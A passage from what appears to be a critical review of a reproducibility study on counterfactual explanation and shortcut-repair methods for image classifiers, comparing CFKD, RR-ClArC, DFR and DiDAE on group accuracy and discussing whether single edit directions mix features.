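| Camelyon17, even | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, uneven | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
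| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine tasks and the second highest on two. On the uneven Camelyon17 data it didn't help, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the edited tissue images and couldn't find what was wrong with them. This is a serious limitation for medical use, because the method relies on people judging the edits and is hard to fix when they can't tell which edits are good.

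The other methods depend heavily on knowing the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender replaced the correct shortcut labels with labels from clustered heatmaps, RR-ClArC's accuracy on follicles dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no repair. Choosing the best version of a repaired classifier was also difficult, because most validation sets had only two pictures in each rare group, so one changed answer could move the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. CFKD avoids this problem by choosing the version whose counterfactuals the teacher most often accepts.

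This reproducibility study isn't independent evidence for CFKD, because Sidney Bender is the first author of the papers that introduced and extended the method, and several of CFKD's results are the same figures that Bender, Delzer and colleagues published in 2025. DFR was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend retraining on new images, and the study had none available. CFKD had the help of an oracle, which a real auditor would usually lack.

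### Do single directions mix features?

Bender, Kunz and colleagues say that DiDAE changes one concept at a time and that a global method can't, because it moves straight toward the decision boundary and so changes everything the classifier uses at once. They apply this criticism to three earlier methods, Sobieski and Biecek's, TIME and LeapFactual, and say that each produces only one direction per classifier.

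The toy example showed that the geometry is sound, but the mixing isn't necessarily a mistake. The team's plots indicate that the blond-hair classifier relied about equally on hair color and sex before its repair. An edit that changed both was therefore a fair description of that classifier, although the pictures alone couldn't show that the classifier used both.

The team never ran Sobieski and Biecek's method, so the experiments are weaker evidence about it than the claim suggests. They used the plain autoencoder to represent the whole family, without the line search that Sobieski and Biecek use on every picture. The autoencoder also scored zero for diversity on all three tasks because it had only one direction, so its two edits of each picture were the same.

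Sobieski and Biecek's method wouldn't have this problem, because it yields a different g-direction from each source image and up to 512 h-directions. The claim that it yields a single direction is therefore wrong.

The criticism that the directions are entangled is more plausible, because the age direction changed several attributes at once and nothing guarantees that the h-directions are less entangled. They are perpendicular to one another, but the SVD atoms were too, and those still mixed horizontal and vertical position. Nobody has measured whether h-directions separate a planted shortcut from the true cause. One could test this by computing them for the blond-hair classifier and plotting their effects on hair color and sex, as the team did for its own edits.

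However, that plot would need a different way to measure the attributes. On faces, the team measured hair color and sex with an oracle network they had fine-tuned on the same labels they used to build DiDAE's dictionary. They acknowledge that this favors DiDAE on diversity and two other measures. Sharing labels also makes it unsurprising that DiDAE's edits ran parallel to the oracle's axes. The evidence from the squares is stronger because the team could read both brightness values directly from the picture.

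The two approaches could also be combined, with Sobieski and Biecek's search finding a global direction d and a dictionary splitting it into parts. If the dictionary's atoms v_1, v_2, … are perpendicular and span the whole code, d is exactly the sum (d · v_1)v_1 + (d · v_2)v_2 + …, and an auditor can test each part on the classifier separately. Combining them would require a dictionary for the diffusion autoencoder's semantic code, since the public one describes CLIP's, and the parts would be only as meaningful as the dictionary's atoms.
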